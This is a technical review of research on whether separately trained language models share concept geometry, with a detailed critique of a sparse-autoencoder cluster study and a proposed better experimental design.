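Language models from different families have different coordinates and often different widths, so directly comparing their vectors for "harbour" is meaningless. Researchers can instead compare where "harbour" lies relative to a few hundred other words in each model. Recent studies find considerable agreement in these relative positions, but its source is harder to identify because the models learn from much of the same text, some share a vocabulary of tokens, and researchers often average many samples before comparing them.

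### Concepts as clouds of points

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 base models (models without instruction tuning) from six families:

| Family | Number of models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | 0.5 to 32 billion |
| Pythia | 6 | 0.4 to 12 billion |
| Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 | 4 | 7 to 13 billion |
| Mistral | 4 | 3 to 24 billion |
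| Gemma 2 | 2 | 2 and 9 billion |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 1 | 7 billion |

Models within a family are often far from independent. All six Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, and Mistral AI made the three smallest of its models compared here by pruning a 24-billion-parameter model and training the pruned models to imitate it. Comparisons between families are therefore more informative.

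Hu and colleagues treat a concept as the cloud of activations that one word produces across contexts. They compared the internal shape of these clouds using 40 words, with 100 Wikipedia passages for each. They compared the arrangement of different concepts by putting about 300 words into six fixed templates. One template was neutral ("Thinking of the following concept: w."), and the other five brought out the word's category, perceptual properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge.

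They measured agreement between models with CKA. Each comparison had only about a hundred words, so ordinary CKA would be high by chance. They therefore used an unbiased version and calibrated it with 200 shuffles. At matching relative depths, most pairs of models had a CKA above 0.7 through nearly all layers, both for the shape of the clouds and for the arrangement of concepts.

Two controls test simpler explanations for the agreement between models. In the first, the researchers scrambled the words of the templates, which keeps the tokens and positions but destroys the meaning of the context. Agreement fell, and the drop was larger in deeper layers, so shared tokens and positions can't explain all of the agreement. But scrambled text is unusual input, and some of the drop may come from the models responding erratically to it.

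The other control compared each language model with two sets of plain word embeddings, Word2Vec and GloVe. Language models agreed with each other much more than with these embeddings. If they agreed only because they all encode simple word co-occurrence counts, the two levels of agreement should have been about the same. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the co-occurrence explanation, but weaker evidence against shared training text in general. Language models can learn the same longer-range patterns from the same web pages, while Word2Vec and GloVe give each word a fixed vector that can't change with the template.

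### Predicting how context moves a concept

Hu and colleagues also tested whether context moves concepts in the same way in different models. They define the displacement of word $w$ in template $\tau$ as

$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0)$$

where $r$ is the activation and $\tau_0$ is the neutral template. Under the additive model used earlier for months and templates, this becomes

$$\phi(w,\tau) = (b_\tau - b_{\tau_0}) + (e_{w,\tau} - e_{w,\tau_0})$$

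The word's own effect cancels. The first bracket is a shift that all words share, and the second is the word's individual response to the context.

Judging by the spread the paper reports, the typical displacement across about 1,000 words was 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction. Unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees away, so much of the movement is common to all words. This fits the earlier finding that a new context moves all seven weekdays together. The paper instead emphasises the differences between words, because the leading principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance. That low percentage can be consistent with a large shared movement, since principal component analysis normally subtracts the average displacement first.

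Words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words such as "carpet" tended to deviate less from the average direction than abstract words such as "belief" (−0.21 to −0.41).

To test whether models share these responses, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B to predict displacements in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B:

1. Set aside 20% of the words as test words and keep the rest for training.
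2. In Qwen, compute the cosine $s_j$ between the test word's displacement and the displacement of each training word $w_j$.
3. In the target model, average the training words' displacements with those cosines as weights:

$$\hat\phi(w_{\mathrm{test}},\tau) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi(w_j,\tau)}{\sum_j |s_j|}$$

4. Compare the prediction with the test word's true displacement in the target model.

Suppose "ship" and "bridge" were the only training words, and their displacements in Qwen had cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 with the displacement for "harbour". The predicted displacement for "harbour" in Llama would be two thirds of Llama's displacement for "ship" plus one third of its displacement for "bridge". This calculation doesn't require a map between the two models' coordinates.

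One score is the rank correlation between predicted and true lengths. The other is the cosine between predicted and true displacements after subtracting the average training displacement, so that the shared shift doesn't raise the score. Chance is close to zero for both, which the researchers confirmed by shuffling the weights and by replacing each prediction with random noise. The real predictions scored above zero on both measures for all three target models at all three depths tested. The paper plots the scores without stating their values, and describes the length correlations as "well above zero".

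Averaging can't explain this result, because each displacement comes from just two prompts. But shuffled weights are a fairly weak baseline. Similar words probably respond similarly to context in any competent model, so weights taken from Word2Vec might also beat shuffled ones. A stronger test would compare Qwen's displacement weights with weights based on Word2Vec or on Qwen's neutral activations. If those predicted equally well, the models might have little in common beyond which words they treat as similar.

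Agreement was also higher for more capable models. When Hu and colleagues compared displacements in other models with those in Qwen2.5-32B, CKA correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but at only 0.31 with model size. However, five of the 16 models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and so probably share training data with the reference model. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of capability from that of training data quality.

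### Why differences agree when positions do not

In a larger study, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models and 25 vision models. They reported that the differences between concept representations are much more similar across models than the representations themselves. These differences, which they call displacements, run from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", rather than from one context to another.

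For concepts, they used categories found in both ImageNet-22K, a collection of labelled images, and a list of common words. They represented each by a centroid. They reduced each model's vectors to 500 dimensions, then whitened them, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. Next, they fitted one Procrustes rotation on 10,000 matched concepts and tested it on others. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the aligned vectors for concept $i$, the two main scores are

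$$\text{pointwise} = \cos(a_i, b_i), \qquad \text{displacement} = \cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

Single samples were photographs and captions from another dataset, Flickr30k.

| Models compared | Pointwise, concepts | Displacement, concepts | Displacement, single samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Two vision models | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| One of each | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

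It seems odd that "dog" minus "cat" could match so well when "dog" and "cat" each match poorly. The reason is a step called mean restoration. The researchers subtract each model's mean vector before fitting the rotation, then add it back, so that

$$a_i = u_i + m_a, \qquad b_i = v_i + m_b$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the centred vectors, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the two models' means in the new coordinates. The means cancel in the differences $a_i - a_j$ and $b_i - b_j$ but not in the pointwise score, and the rotation was not fitted to align the means.

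For example, suppose all centred vectors have length 1, and the two vectors for each concept have a cosine of 0.91. Now add to each model's vectors a constant of length 1.24, with the two constants at right angles to each other and to the centred vectors. The pointwise cosine becomes

$$\frac{0.91}{1 + 1.24^2} \approx 0.36$$

The concepts have not moved relative to one another, so the low pointwise score gives little reason to think that the models arrange them differently. Procrustes disparity, CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances all ignore a shift shared by all concepts, so the displacement score is the one to compare with them.

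Shang and colleagues argue that pointwise similarity and displacement similarity measure different things. Their evidence is that fine-tuning a vision model changed its pointwise similarity to the original by less than 0.05 but lowered displacement similarity in deep layers from 1.0 to 0.72. A large mean vector that hardly moved during fine-tuning would produce the same pattern.

Constant shifts also matter inside a single model. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) studied 101 basic concepts in 135 languages, using one translation model. Subtracting each language's mean vector raised the ratio of distances between concepts to distances within them from 1.15 to 2.46. The ratio was 2.60 across languages with different scripts, so shared spelling doesn't explain the separation. But a single encoder processes all the languages, so this is much weaker evidence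 of universality than agreement between separately trained models.

### Whitening, averaging and untrained networks

The alignment in Shang and colleagues is less strict than it sounds. They allow only rotations and reflections, but whitening has already stretched or compressed every direction. If $\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_{500}$ are the canonical correlations between two whitened representations, the best rotation gives an average displacement cosine of about

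$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\rho_i$$

This is the SVCCA score for the same 500 directions, and SVCCA ignores stretching. The 0.91 therefore means that a linear map can recover most of one language model's arrangement from another's, though the distances between concepts may still differ. The score avoids the inflation that affects SVCCA on small sets because the researchers fitted the rotation on many concepts and tested it on different ones.

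Whitening also gives weak directions as much influence as strong ones, so models that agree only on the strongest directions are less likely to score high. For single captions, agreement between language models fell from 0.84 with 100 dimensions to 0.73 with 500, so the weaker directions match less well.

Averaging samples into centroids probably raised the score for concepts. If each sample is a shared part plus noise that is independent between models, averaging $n$ samples divides the variance of the noise by $n$. On that assumption, averaging about four samples would raise a cosine from 0.73 to 0.91. But the single samples and the concepts came from different datasets, so averaging may not explain the whole gap. Although averaging can't create agreement from unrelated noise, it can turn weak agreement between samples into strong agreement between centroids, so a score of 0.91 for centroids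 doesn't mean two models represent individual sentences almost identically.

Averaging may also explain some of the hierarchy that Shang and colleagues report inside each model. The vector from a parent concept such as "mammal" to a child such as "dog" is, on average, at right angles to the parent's vector, and the vectors from a parent to two of its children have an average cosine of −0.30. If a parent's centroid were exactly the average of its children's centroids, the first result would follow from arithmetic, and with four equally distant children the second would be −0.33. The pattern disappears when a random unrelated concept replaces the parent, but it would also disappear if averaging were the cause.

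The researchers also ran the comparison on untrained networks with different random starting weights. Displacement similarity was close to zero, so architecture alone doesn't produce the agreement between trained models. Shared training text could still explain it, since the untrained networks haven't learned from any text. A third score, $\cos(a_i - b_i,\; a_j - b_j)$, measures whether the offset between two models is the same for different inputs. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 even in the untrained networks. This score is high whenever the restored means differ, so a high value isn't evidence of learning.

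### Token embeddings within one family

A language model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table before its first layer. At the output, it compares its final activation with a table of unembedding vectors to score possible next tokens. Some models use one table for both. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared these tables within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They took the same 20,000 tokens from each model in a family, computed the cosine similarity between every pair of their vectors, and correlated the results across models, which is a form of RSA.

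Most correlations were high, even between models with different widths. But models within a family share a tokenizer, and Lee and colleagues assume that they share much of their training data too. This result alone is weak evidence that separate training leads to the same geometry.

The Gemma 2 models were an exception, as they had low correlations with one another. The larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output tables, were a partial exception. Their unembeddings agreed closely, but their input embeddings did not. So sharing a tokenizer and training on similar text doesn't guarantee that models will arrange their embeddings similarly. The Llama result suggests that predicting the next token constrains the output table much more than the input table, although the researchers leave the cause open.

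They also tested whether steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, transfer between models. They used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from one model's unembeddings to another's, then passed the steering vectors through it. Vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models usually affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own vectors did. This is evidence that the similarity extends beyond the token tables, though only between related models.

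### Translating without matched examples

Most comparisons start with matched items, such as the activations of the same word in both models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked without matched items. They used models that turn a whole passage into one vector, and trained a translator called vec2vec on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages.

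The translator is trained with several objectives. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, which pushes the translations towards the distribution of the real vectors. Translating a vector there and back should return the original, and inner products between translated vectors should resemble those in the target space. No objective specifies which vectors in the two spaces correspond, so the translator has to rely on the shape of the whole collection. As with Gromov-Wasserstein matching, this can work only if the arrangement isn't too symmetric.

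In each test, the translated vector had to be closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates:

| Test | Correct without translation | Correct with vec2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, models built on the same base model | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Wikipedia passages, models built on different base models | 0% | 82–100% |
| Medical records, models built on different base models | not given | 1–60% |
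| Wikipedia passages, text models and CLIP | not applicable | 0–72% |

CLIP is a model trained on images and text together. The first row is a control for shared ancestry. Three of the models began as versions of BERT, and their vectors nearly always matched without translation. Comparing only such models would have made a common origin look like convergence. Shared ancestry can't explain the second row, and chance accuracy is about 0.01%.

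This is some of the strongest evidence that separately trained models have a similar large-scale arrangement, but it has limits. Both sets of passages came from the same dataset, so the two models were representing the same mixture of topics. Accuracy dropped sharply on medical records, which differ from that mixture. The translator is also a nonlinear network that can change the distances between points, so its success doesn't show that distances match across the models. *mini-vec2vec* takes a stricter approach to the same task by using linear transformations. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues report the best result from several starting points. Picking the best run can't raise accuracy from chance to 82%, but a typical run may do worse.

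The experiment also shows why failed matching is weak evidence that two spaces differ. For models with different base models, a Gromov-Wasserstein search matched almost no passages correctly, even though the passages had counterparts in the other space and vec2vec found the shared structure.

### What shared text can explain

Large models share many sources of training data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM also used Wikipedia and books. It argues that the more two training sets overlap, the more similar the resulting representations should be. Shang and colleagues say that fully separate training data is impossible for models of this size.

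Even with no documents in common, two collections of English text would mention neighbouring months together at similar rates. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from such regularities. They also predict that historical years lie along a smooth curve and that a linear readout can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry of concept hierarchies to co-occurrence too. Models trained on separate English texts should therefore share all of these arrangements.

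Comparing language models with vision models reduces the influence of shared text. For concepts, Shang and colleagues found a displacement similarity of 0.49 between the two types, compared with 0.91 between language models. On single samples, Llama 3 8B agreed almost equally well with CLIP (0.311), a vision model trained with captions, and DINO (0.306), one trained without them. Captions could carry word statistics into a vision model, but DINO's similar score suggests that some of the agreement comes from structure that both images and language reflect. Shared text can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between 0.49 and 0.91, because images and words also carry different information.

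*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) aligns separate collections of vectors from different types of data without pairs, class labels or shared reference points. To test more directly whether word statistics explain the similarity between language models, researchers could train several models on text with different co-occurrence patterns. They could then compare each model with the others and with word embeddings trained on its own text. If concepts were arranged similarly across the models but not across the embeddings, word statistics could not fully explain the similarity.

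## Measuring clusters before and after sparse encoding

In May 2025, Sun and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how an SAE changes the arrangement of clusters. They compared clusters in the activations of three models with clusters in the matching latent codes. From this comparison and two further experiments, they conclude that encoding compresses the global arrangement, that the codes lie on several joined surfaces of different dimensions, and that pushing clusters apart improves reconstruction. Their tables are detailed enough to check all three conclusions, and the evidence for each is weak.

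### The experiment

The study used published SAEs for GPT-2 Small (layer 11), Pythia-70M (layer 5) and Gemma 2 2B (layer 19). These SAEs have 28 to 64 times as many latents as there are activation dimensions. Layer numbers start at zero, so the GPT-2 and Pythia activations come from the final layer, just before the model predicts the next token. Clusters there may reflect which words are likely to come next as much as what the current word means. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that SAE reconstruction error varies substantially between layers, so a result from one layer may not hold at another.

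The comparison had four steps:

1. Run 60 short prompts about months, 35 about weekdays and 72 about the first twelve chemical elements.
2. Scale every activation and every code to length one, then reduce each set separately to 50 dimensions with UMAP.
3. Run HDBSCAN on each map with a minimum cluster size of 10.
4. Compute the average intrinsic dimension and Betti 0 of the clusters, the MST weight of their centroids, and the Procrustes disparity between the two sets of centroids.

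The table gives the results before and after encoding. The mean tree edge, which the paper doesn't give, is each MST weight divided by the number of edges in the tree.

| Model | Concept | Clusters | MST weight | Mean tree edge | Procrustes disparity | Intrinsic dimension | Betti 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Months | 22 → 18 | 196.57 → 101.16 | 9.4 → 6.0 | 0.61 | 3.01 → 3.25 | 21.09 → 26.11 |
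| GPT-2 Small | Weekdays | 9 → 9 | 94.57 → 73.61 | 11.8 → 9.2 | 0.30 | 3.29 → 3.78 | 25.67 → 26.00 |
| GPT-2 Small | Elements | 27 → 23 | 119.87 → 130.50 | 4.6 → 5.9 | 0.63 | 2.58 → 2.86 | 30.74 → 36.74 |
| Pythia-70M | Months | 18 → 17 | 165.13 → 90.95 | 9.7 → 5.7 | 0.52 | 3.01 → 3.15 | 26.67 → 28.24 |
| Pythia-70M | Weekdays | 6 → 8 | 59.32 → 55.21 | 11.9 → 7.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 → 3.81 | 35.83 → 27.38 |
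| Pythia-70M | Elements | 22 → 26 | 96.80 → 74.80 | 4.6 → 3.0 | 0.61 | 3.19 → 2.62 | 34.55 → 27.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Months | 21 → 18 | 199.27 → 113.75 | 10.0 → 6.7 | 0.40 | 2.77 → 3.00 | 18.81 → 22.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Weekdays | 8 → 6 | 80.46 → 67.67 | 11.5 → 13.5 | 0.18 | 3.80 → 4.24 | 28.88 → 39.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Elements | 23 → 22 | 172.65 → 102.28 | 7.8 → 4.9 | 0.53 | 2.89 → 3.13 | 26.45 → 27.43 |

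### Did the arrangement shrink?

The MST weight falls in eight of the nine cases, which Sun and colleagues interpret as compression. Part of the drop comes from having fewer clusters, since a tree with fewer points has fewer edges. The mean edge length falls in seven cases. For weekdays in Gemma, the total weight drops only because eight clusters became six, and the remaining clusters are further apart on average. For elements in GPT-2, both the weight and the mean edge length rise.

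Separately fitted UMAP maps have no common scale, so their distances are not comparable. If they were, seven out of nine would still be a fairly consistent pattern. The distances in the table also seem to depend more on UMAP than on the models. Before encoding, the mean edge for weekdays is 11.8, 11.9 and 11.5 in three models whose activations have 768, 512 and 2,304 dimensions. For months it is 9.4, 9.7 and 10.0, although the values for elements vary more. Such different models would be unlikely to agree this closely on weekdays and months if the distances reflected each model's own geometry.

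The study doesn't report the spread of the centroids in the original activation space. The fall in MST weight may reflect a real difference between activations and codes, such as how strongly neighbouring groups connect in UMAP's graph, but it can't establish that the codes are more compressed.

### What the clusters contain

For months in Pythia, the number of clusters times the average Betti 0 is 480 both before encoding (18 × 26.67) and after it (17 × 28.24). That product equals 60 prompts times eight token positions, so Betti 0 almost certainly counts the points in each cluster here, rather than the separate pieces it was supposed to count. This happens when the points in a cluster are all more than 0.1 apart on the map.

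The total of 480 also means many of the points aren't words. The 60 prompts contain only about 240 words and punctuation marks. Even with a start-of-text marker for each prompt and a few words split into pieces, about a third of the points must be padding (filler that makes all prompts equally long) or positions that the filter blanked out. Only 64 of the 480 points are month names, so the centroids mostly describe something other than months. The totals for the other models and concepts suggest the same problem.

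Sun and colleagues take the higher Betti 0 in seven cases as a sign that clusters split into more parts, which they link to the SAE separating overlapping features. If Betti 0 is just cluster size, it rose mainly because similar numbers of points formed fewer clusters. In the two cases where it fell, weekdays and elements in Pythia, the number of clusters increased.

The average intrinsic dimension rises in eight cases, although the text of the paper gives seven. It is unclear how the researchers calculated this dimension, because their formula counts the principal components that each hold more than about 1% of a cluster's variance, while their pseudocode uses TwoNN, which estimates dimension from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Either way, they calculated it on the UMAP map, so it doesn't measure a cluster's dimension in the codes themselves.

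Their explanation is also hard to test, because they suggest that a higher dimension indicates less overlap between features whether Betti 0 rises or falls. Neither case covers elements in Pythia, where both the dimension and Betti 0 fall.

### Is a disparity of 0.6 large?

The disparities range from 0.15 to 0.63, and Sun and colleagues conclude that encoding always rearranges the centroids. However, the clusters may not be matched correctly, and the researchers don't report the disparity between two unrelated arrangements.

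That chance level depends on the number of clusters. Because random points in 50 dimensions are nearly equidistant, one small set can be rotated to nearly match another. A rough calculation for $K$ points spread evenly over all 50 dimensions gives a rescaled disparity of about $K/100$, which would be 0.06 to 0.09 for weekdays, about 0.18 for months and about 0.22 for elements.

The reported values are two to three and a half times higher but follow the same order within each model, with weekdays lowest and elements highest. The chance level would be higher if the points were spread unevenly across the dimensions, as they probably are in UMAP maps. With so few points to compare, the disparity of 0.15 for weekdays in Pythia is therefore no evidence that the SAE preserved their arrangement.

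Two baselines would make these numbers easier to interpret. Shuffling the centroid labels would give the disparity for unrelated arrangements. Running UMAP and HDBSCAN twice on the same activations with different random seeds would show how much disparity the method produces without an SAE.

### Does noise reveal stratified codes?

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues added random noise to the activations for nine concepts and encoded the result. They used ten noise levels, with standard deviations from 0 to 10. They doubled the noise for the 100 most frequently active features and reduced it to a fifth for the others. They then measured the rank of the codes, the number of independent directions the codes span.

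They arranged the codes into three tables, by prompt, by token position and by latent. The ranks by prompt and position stayed constant as the noise grew, but the rank by latent rose:

| Model | Months | Weekdays | Elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 146 → 360 | 88 → 183 | 241 → 645 |
| Pythia-70M | 216 → 360 | 124 → 183 | 375 → 592 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 118 → 237 | 82 → 165 | 179 → 320 |

The researchers take this rise as proof that the codes are stratified, meaning they lie on several smooth surfaces of different dimensions. They argue that data on a single smooth surface would keep a constant rank when perturbed.

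This is not true in general. Points on a straight line through the origin in three-dimensional space have rank 1. Adding a little noise in every direction raises the rank to 3, although a line is a single smooth surface. Such noise raises the rank of almost any data that don't already span every available direction.

The ranks also depend on an unusual cut-off. The method discards negligible singular values (the strengths of the data along independent directions) and then the lowest quarter of the rest, so the "rank" is always about three quarters of the number of non-negligible singular values. With 60, 35 and 72 prompts, this gives 45, 26 and 54, which are exactly the ranks by prompt in all three models. Sun and colleagues attribute the constant values to information-rich, consistent prompts, but the cut-off is enough to explain them.

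GPT-2 and Pythia level off at the same ranks because both reach the limits set by the size of each dataset. The months data have 480 token positions, which limits the rank by latent to 360. The 35 weekday prompts have seven positions each, which limits it to 183.

Repeated tokens probably account for some of the rise, because identical activations don't add to the rank until independent noise makes them differ.

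The paper reports an average increase in rank of 57.37% for Pythia, 140.72% for GPT-2 and 141.67% for Gemma. The first two figures match the averages over months, weekdays and elements in its tables, but the same calculation for Gemma gives about 94%.

Sun and colleagues also report that noise increased the average distance between codes 145-fold in Pythia but by only 4.53% in Gemma, and suggest that the representations of larger models are less sensitive to noise. Their formula for this distance compares matrices along a curved space, but their pseudocode computes Euclidean distances between codes. They also used noise of the same absolute strength in every model. For these three concepts, the average distance started at about 9 in Pythia and over 1,100 in Gemma, so the noise was probably much weaker relative to Gemma's activations. This difference in scale can't be the whole explanation,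 though, because the distance in GPT-2 started at about 12 and increased by only 16%.

A better test would apply the same noise to artificial data that match the codes in size and covariance but have no separate surfaces, or strata. If rank rose as much in the artificial data as in the real codes, the rise would not be evidence of stratification. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) use this kind of control for a different question in *Priors in Time*. They found that the intrinsic dimension of activations grows with position in a text, while it stays nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics don't change over time.

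### Does separating clusters improve reconstruction?

The last experiment shifted whole clusters of codes, decoded them, and compared the results with the original activations. For each of five step sizes $\alpha$, Sun and colleagues made ten attempts and kept the codes with the lowest loss. The loss was the mean squared reconstruction error (MSE) plus a Gromov-Wasserstein distance that penalised changes in the arrangement of the codes.

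These are some of the results for months, with the average distance between cluster centres in code space:

| Step size | GPT-2 distance | GPT-2 MSE | Pythia distance | Pythia MSE | Gemma distance | Gemma MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No move | 10.5 | not given | 7.2 | not given | 359 | not given |
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 58.1 | 8.2 | 470.8 | 503 | 44.3 |
| 1.0 | 13.3 | 53.3 | 10.6 | 329.7 | 732 | 42.2 |
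| 1.5 | 16.0 | 48.7 | 13.7 | 247.8 | 839 | 40.1 |

The correlation between distance and error was −0.89 in GPT-2, −0.97 in Pythia and −0.93 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that separating the clusters causes better reconstruction. They also claim to have significantly improved the SAEs without further training. The errors fall as the steps get larger, but the paper doesn't give the error of the unmoved codes, so even the lowest error could be higher than theirs.

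The procedure also selected directly for low error. The Gromov-Wasserstein term was at most 0.42, while the errors were 36 or more, so it made up at most about 1% of the loss. In a second version, the researchers replaced this term with the inverse of the average distance, which rewards separation, and it was even smaller. They argue that because the error term dominates the loss, reducing the error must be what pushes the clusters apart.

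The distances suggest a simpler explanation. According to the text, the clusters moved along the gradient of the loss, but the pseudocode calls the direction `random_grad`. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost always at right angles to one another and to the lines between clusters. Random moves would therefore push clusters apart according to

$$D(\alpha)^2 \approx D(0)^2 + c\,\alpha^2$$

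where $D$ is the average distance and $c$ is a constant. For months in GPT-2, setting $c = 67$ gives distances of 11.3, 12.4, 13.3, 14.4 and 16.2 for the five step sizes. The reported distances are 11.3, 12.4, 13.3, 14.3 and 16.0. The other concepts in GPT-2 and Pythia follow the formula about as well, although Gemma does not.

The second version produced almost the same distances, such as 16.00 instead of 16.01 for months in GPT-2 at the largest step, so the choice of objective seems to have made little difference. The separation probably came from the step size, so the correlation between separation and error is weak evidence that one caused the other.

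A short calculation shows what determines the error. Suppose every code in a cluster moves by $\delta$, and $\bar e$ is the average of $x - \hat x$ in that cluster before the move. The average squared error changes by

$$\lVert W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\delta\rVert^2 - 2\,\bar e^{\top} W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\delta$$

This expression doesn't include the distance to any other cluster. The error falls when the decoded move points towards what the reconstruction lacked, whether or not the move brings clusters closer together.

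Separation alone can't improve reconstruction. The GPT-2 SAE maps 32,768 latents to 768 dimensions, so codes can move in at least 32,000 independent directions without affecting the output. Clusters could move arbitrarily far apart in those directions without changing the error. Some of these moves would make latents negative or activate thousands at once, but so would random moves. The experiment may therefore have reduced the error by making the codes less sparse.

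It is unclear why the error fell so steadily. The expression above is positive on average for purely random moves, so such moves should make reconstruction worse. Keeping the best of ten attempts could turn this into an improvement. The moves may also have shared a direction that helped, such as a general increase in latent values. A shift shared by all clusters wouldn't change the average distance.

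A general increase in latent values could help because SAEs often make them too small. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which two features with true values of 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0. If all the values in the codes were too small by the same proportion, enlarging them would both improve reconstruction and increase the distances between clusters. Multiplying all the codes by a single constant would test this.

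The pattern was least consistent in Gemma. For weekdays, the error rose from 36.09 to 37.96 at the largest step even though the clusters moved further apart. At $\alpha = 1$, the two versions of the loss gave errors of 36.56 and 40.36, a difference nearly as large as the first version's total change across step sizes. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the fall in error was much clearer than the differences between versions.

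### Comparing activations with reconstructions

Sun and colleagues compared activations with codes, but the two can differ even if the SAE is perfect. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) consider activations $y = Az$, where $z$ contains the true features and $A$ compresses them into fewer dimensions. The similarity of two activations then depends on both which features are active and how features overlap.

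Their formula for CKA can be applied to the activations and the features themselves. If $A$ is a random matrix that compresses $n$ uncorrelated features of equal variance into $m$ dimensions, the expected score is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n+1}}$$

For the 768 dimensions and 32,768 latents of the GPT-2 SAE, this is only 0.15. Real features are correlated, so the actual score would probably be higher. But even an SAE that recovered every feature exactly could arrange its codes very differently from the activations. A low score could mean that the SAE removed the overlap between features, as intended.

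Codes can also separate activations that are close together. Lubana and colleagues prove that this must happen when an SAE reconstructs accurately but can use no more latents at once than the data have dimensions locally. For example, an SAE that can use only one latent at a time to cover an arc has to switch latents somewhere along it. Two activations on either side of the switch may be almost identical, yet their codes share no active latent. SAEs that allow 64 or more active latents have more than enough to represent a circle of months alone, but the same latents must also represent everything else in the activation.

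Comparing activations with reconstructions avoids these problems, because both are in the same space. If $c_k$ is the centroid of cluster $k$ in the activations, $\hat c_k$ is its centroid in the reconstructions, and $\bar e_k$ is the cluster's average error, then for any two clusters

$$\hat c_a - \hat c_b = (c_a - c_b) - (\bar e_a - \bar e_b)$$

An error that all clusters share cancels out, and random errors on single tokens mostly average out. The arrangement changes only if the average error differs between clusters. For example, if the SAE moves each centroid 10% closer to the overall mean, every distance between centroids shrinks by 10%, and so does the MST weight, while the MST overlap stays at 1. This would be the kind of compression Sun and colleagues had in mind.

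Bhalla and colleagues made this comparison at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of SAE. They added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstructions gradually covered the shape of each concept, though this took more latents than the concept had dimensions.

They argue that an SAE must preserve geometry if it reconstructs well. This is true if the errors are small compared with the distances between clusters. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, but this leaves room for considerable distortion. If differences between months made up 5% of the total variance, an error of 15% would be three times as large as those differences. Their evidence that the shape survives is mainly plots, which can't rule out moderate changes in distance.

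A few very large values can also inflate measures of explained variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a single principal component can dominate the variance of activations, and that SAEs reconstruct this component almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error coming from it. If this component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained share. With $w_1 = 0.8$, an SAE that explains 85% of the total variance would miss about 75% of the variance outside that component. The missed variance might contain most of the information about how the concepts are arranged.

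*Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), a study of images rather than language models, offers useful additions to the method. It uses RSA to compare images with their codes, both for individual images and for the average distances between classes. It also measures how many of an image's nearest neighbours belong to the same class, before and after encoding. Studies of concepts could similarly report results for single tokens and for centroids separately, since encoding could scatter the tokens of a month without moving its centroid.

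*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies vectors that represent satellite data. It compares each trained SAE with one whose decoder directions stay frozen, to test whether a result depends on the learned dictionary. The trained SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than every baseline at every level of sparsity. If a frozen SAE preserved the arrangement of concepts as well as a trained one, that would be little evidence of what the trained SAE had learned.

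### A sounder test

The following design avoids most of these problems. It starts with labelled month tokens in balanced templates, as in the earlier procedure for measuring activations.

1. **Use the same tokens at every stage.** Compute twelve labelled centroids from the activations, the reconstructions and the codes. This fixes both the number of clusters and the matching between them. Exclude padding and start-of-text markers.
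2. **Measure distances in the original spaces.** For activations and reconstructions, report the ratio of the two MST weights, the MST overlap, and the distance each centroid moved as a share of the total spread. For codes, use MST overlap and RSA, and check for tied distances first.
3. **Estimate the sampling error.** Compute the same measures between two halves of the templates, using activations only. A change after encoding matters only if it is larger than the difference between the halves.
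4. **Shuffle the reconstruction errors.** Within each template, assign every token the error vector of a randomly chosen month, then recompute the centroids. This keeps the size and direction of the errors but breaks their connection with particular months. If the real errors change the arrangement more than the shuffled ones, the SAE affects some months differently from others.
5. **Compare several SAEs.** Include different random seeds, sparsity levels and layers, as well as a frozen decoder. Where one component dominates the activations, repeat the measurements without it.
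6. **Repeat with other concepts.** Twelve months provide only eleven tree edges, so a single concept can't support a general claim about SAEs.

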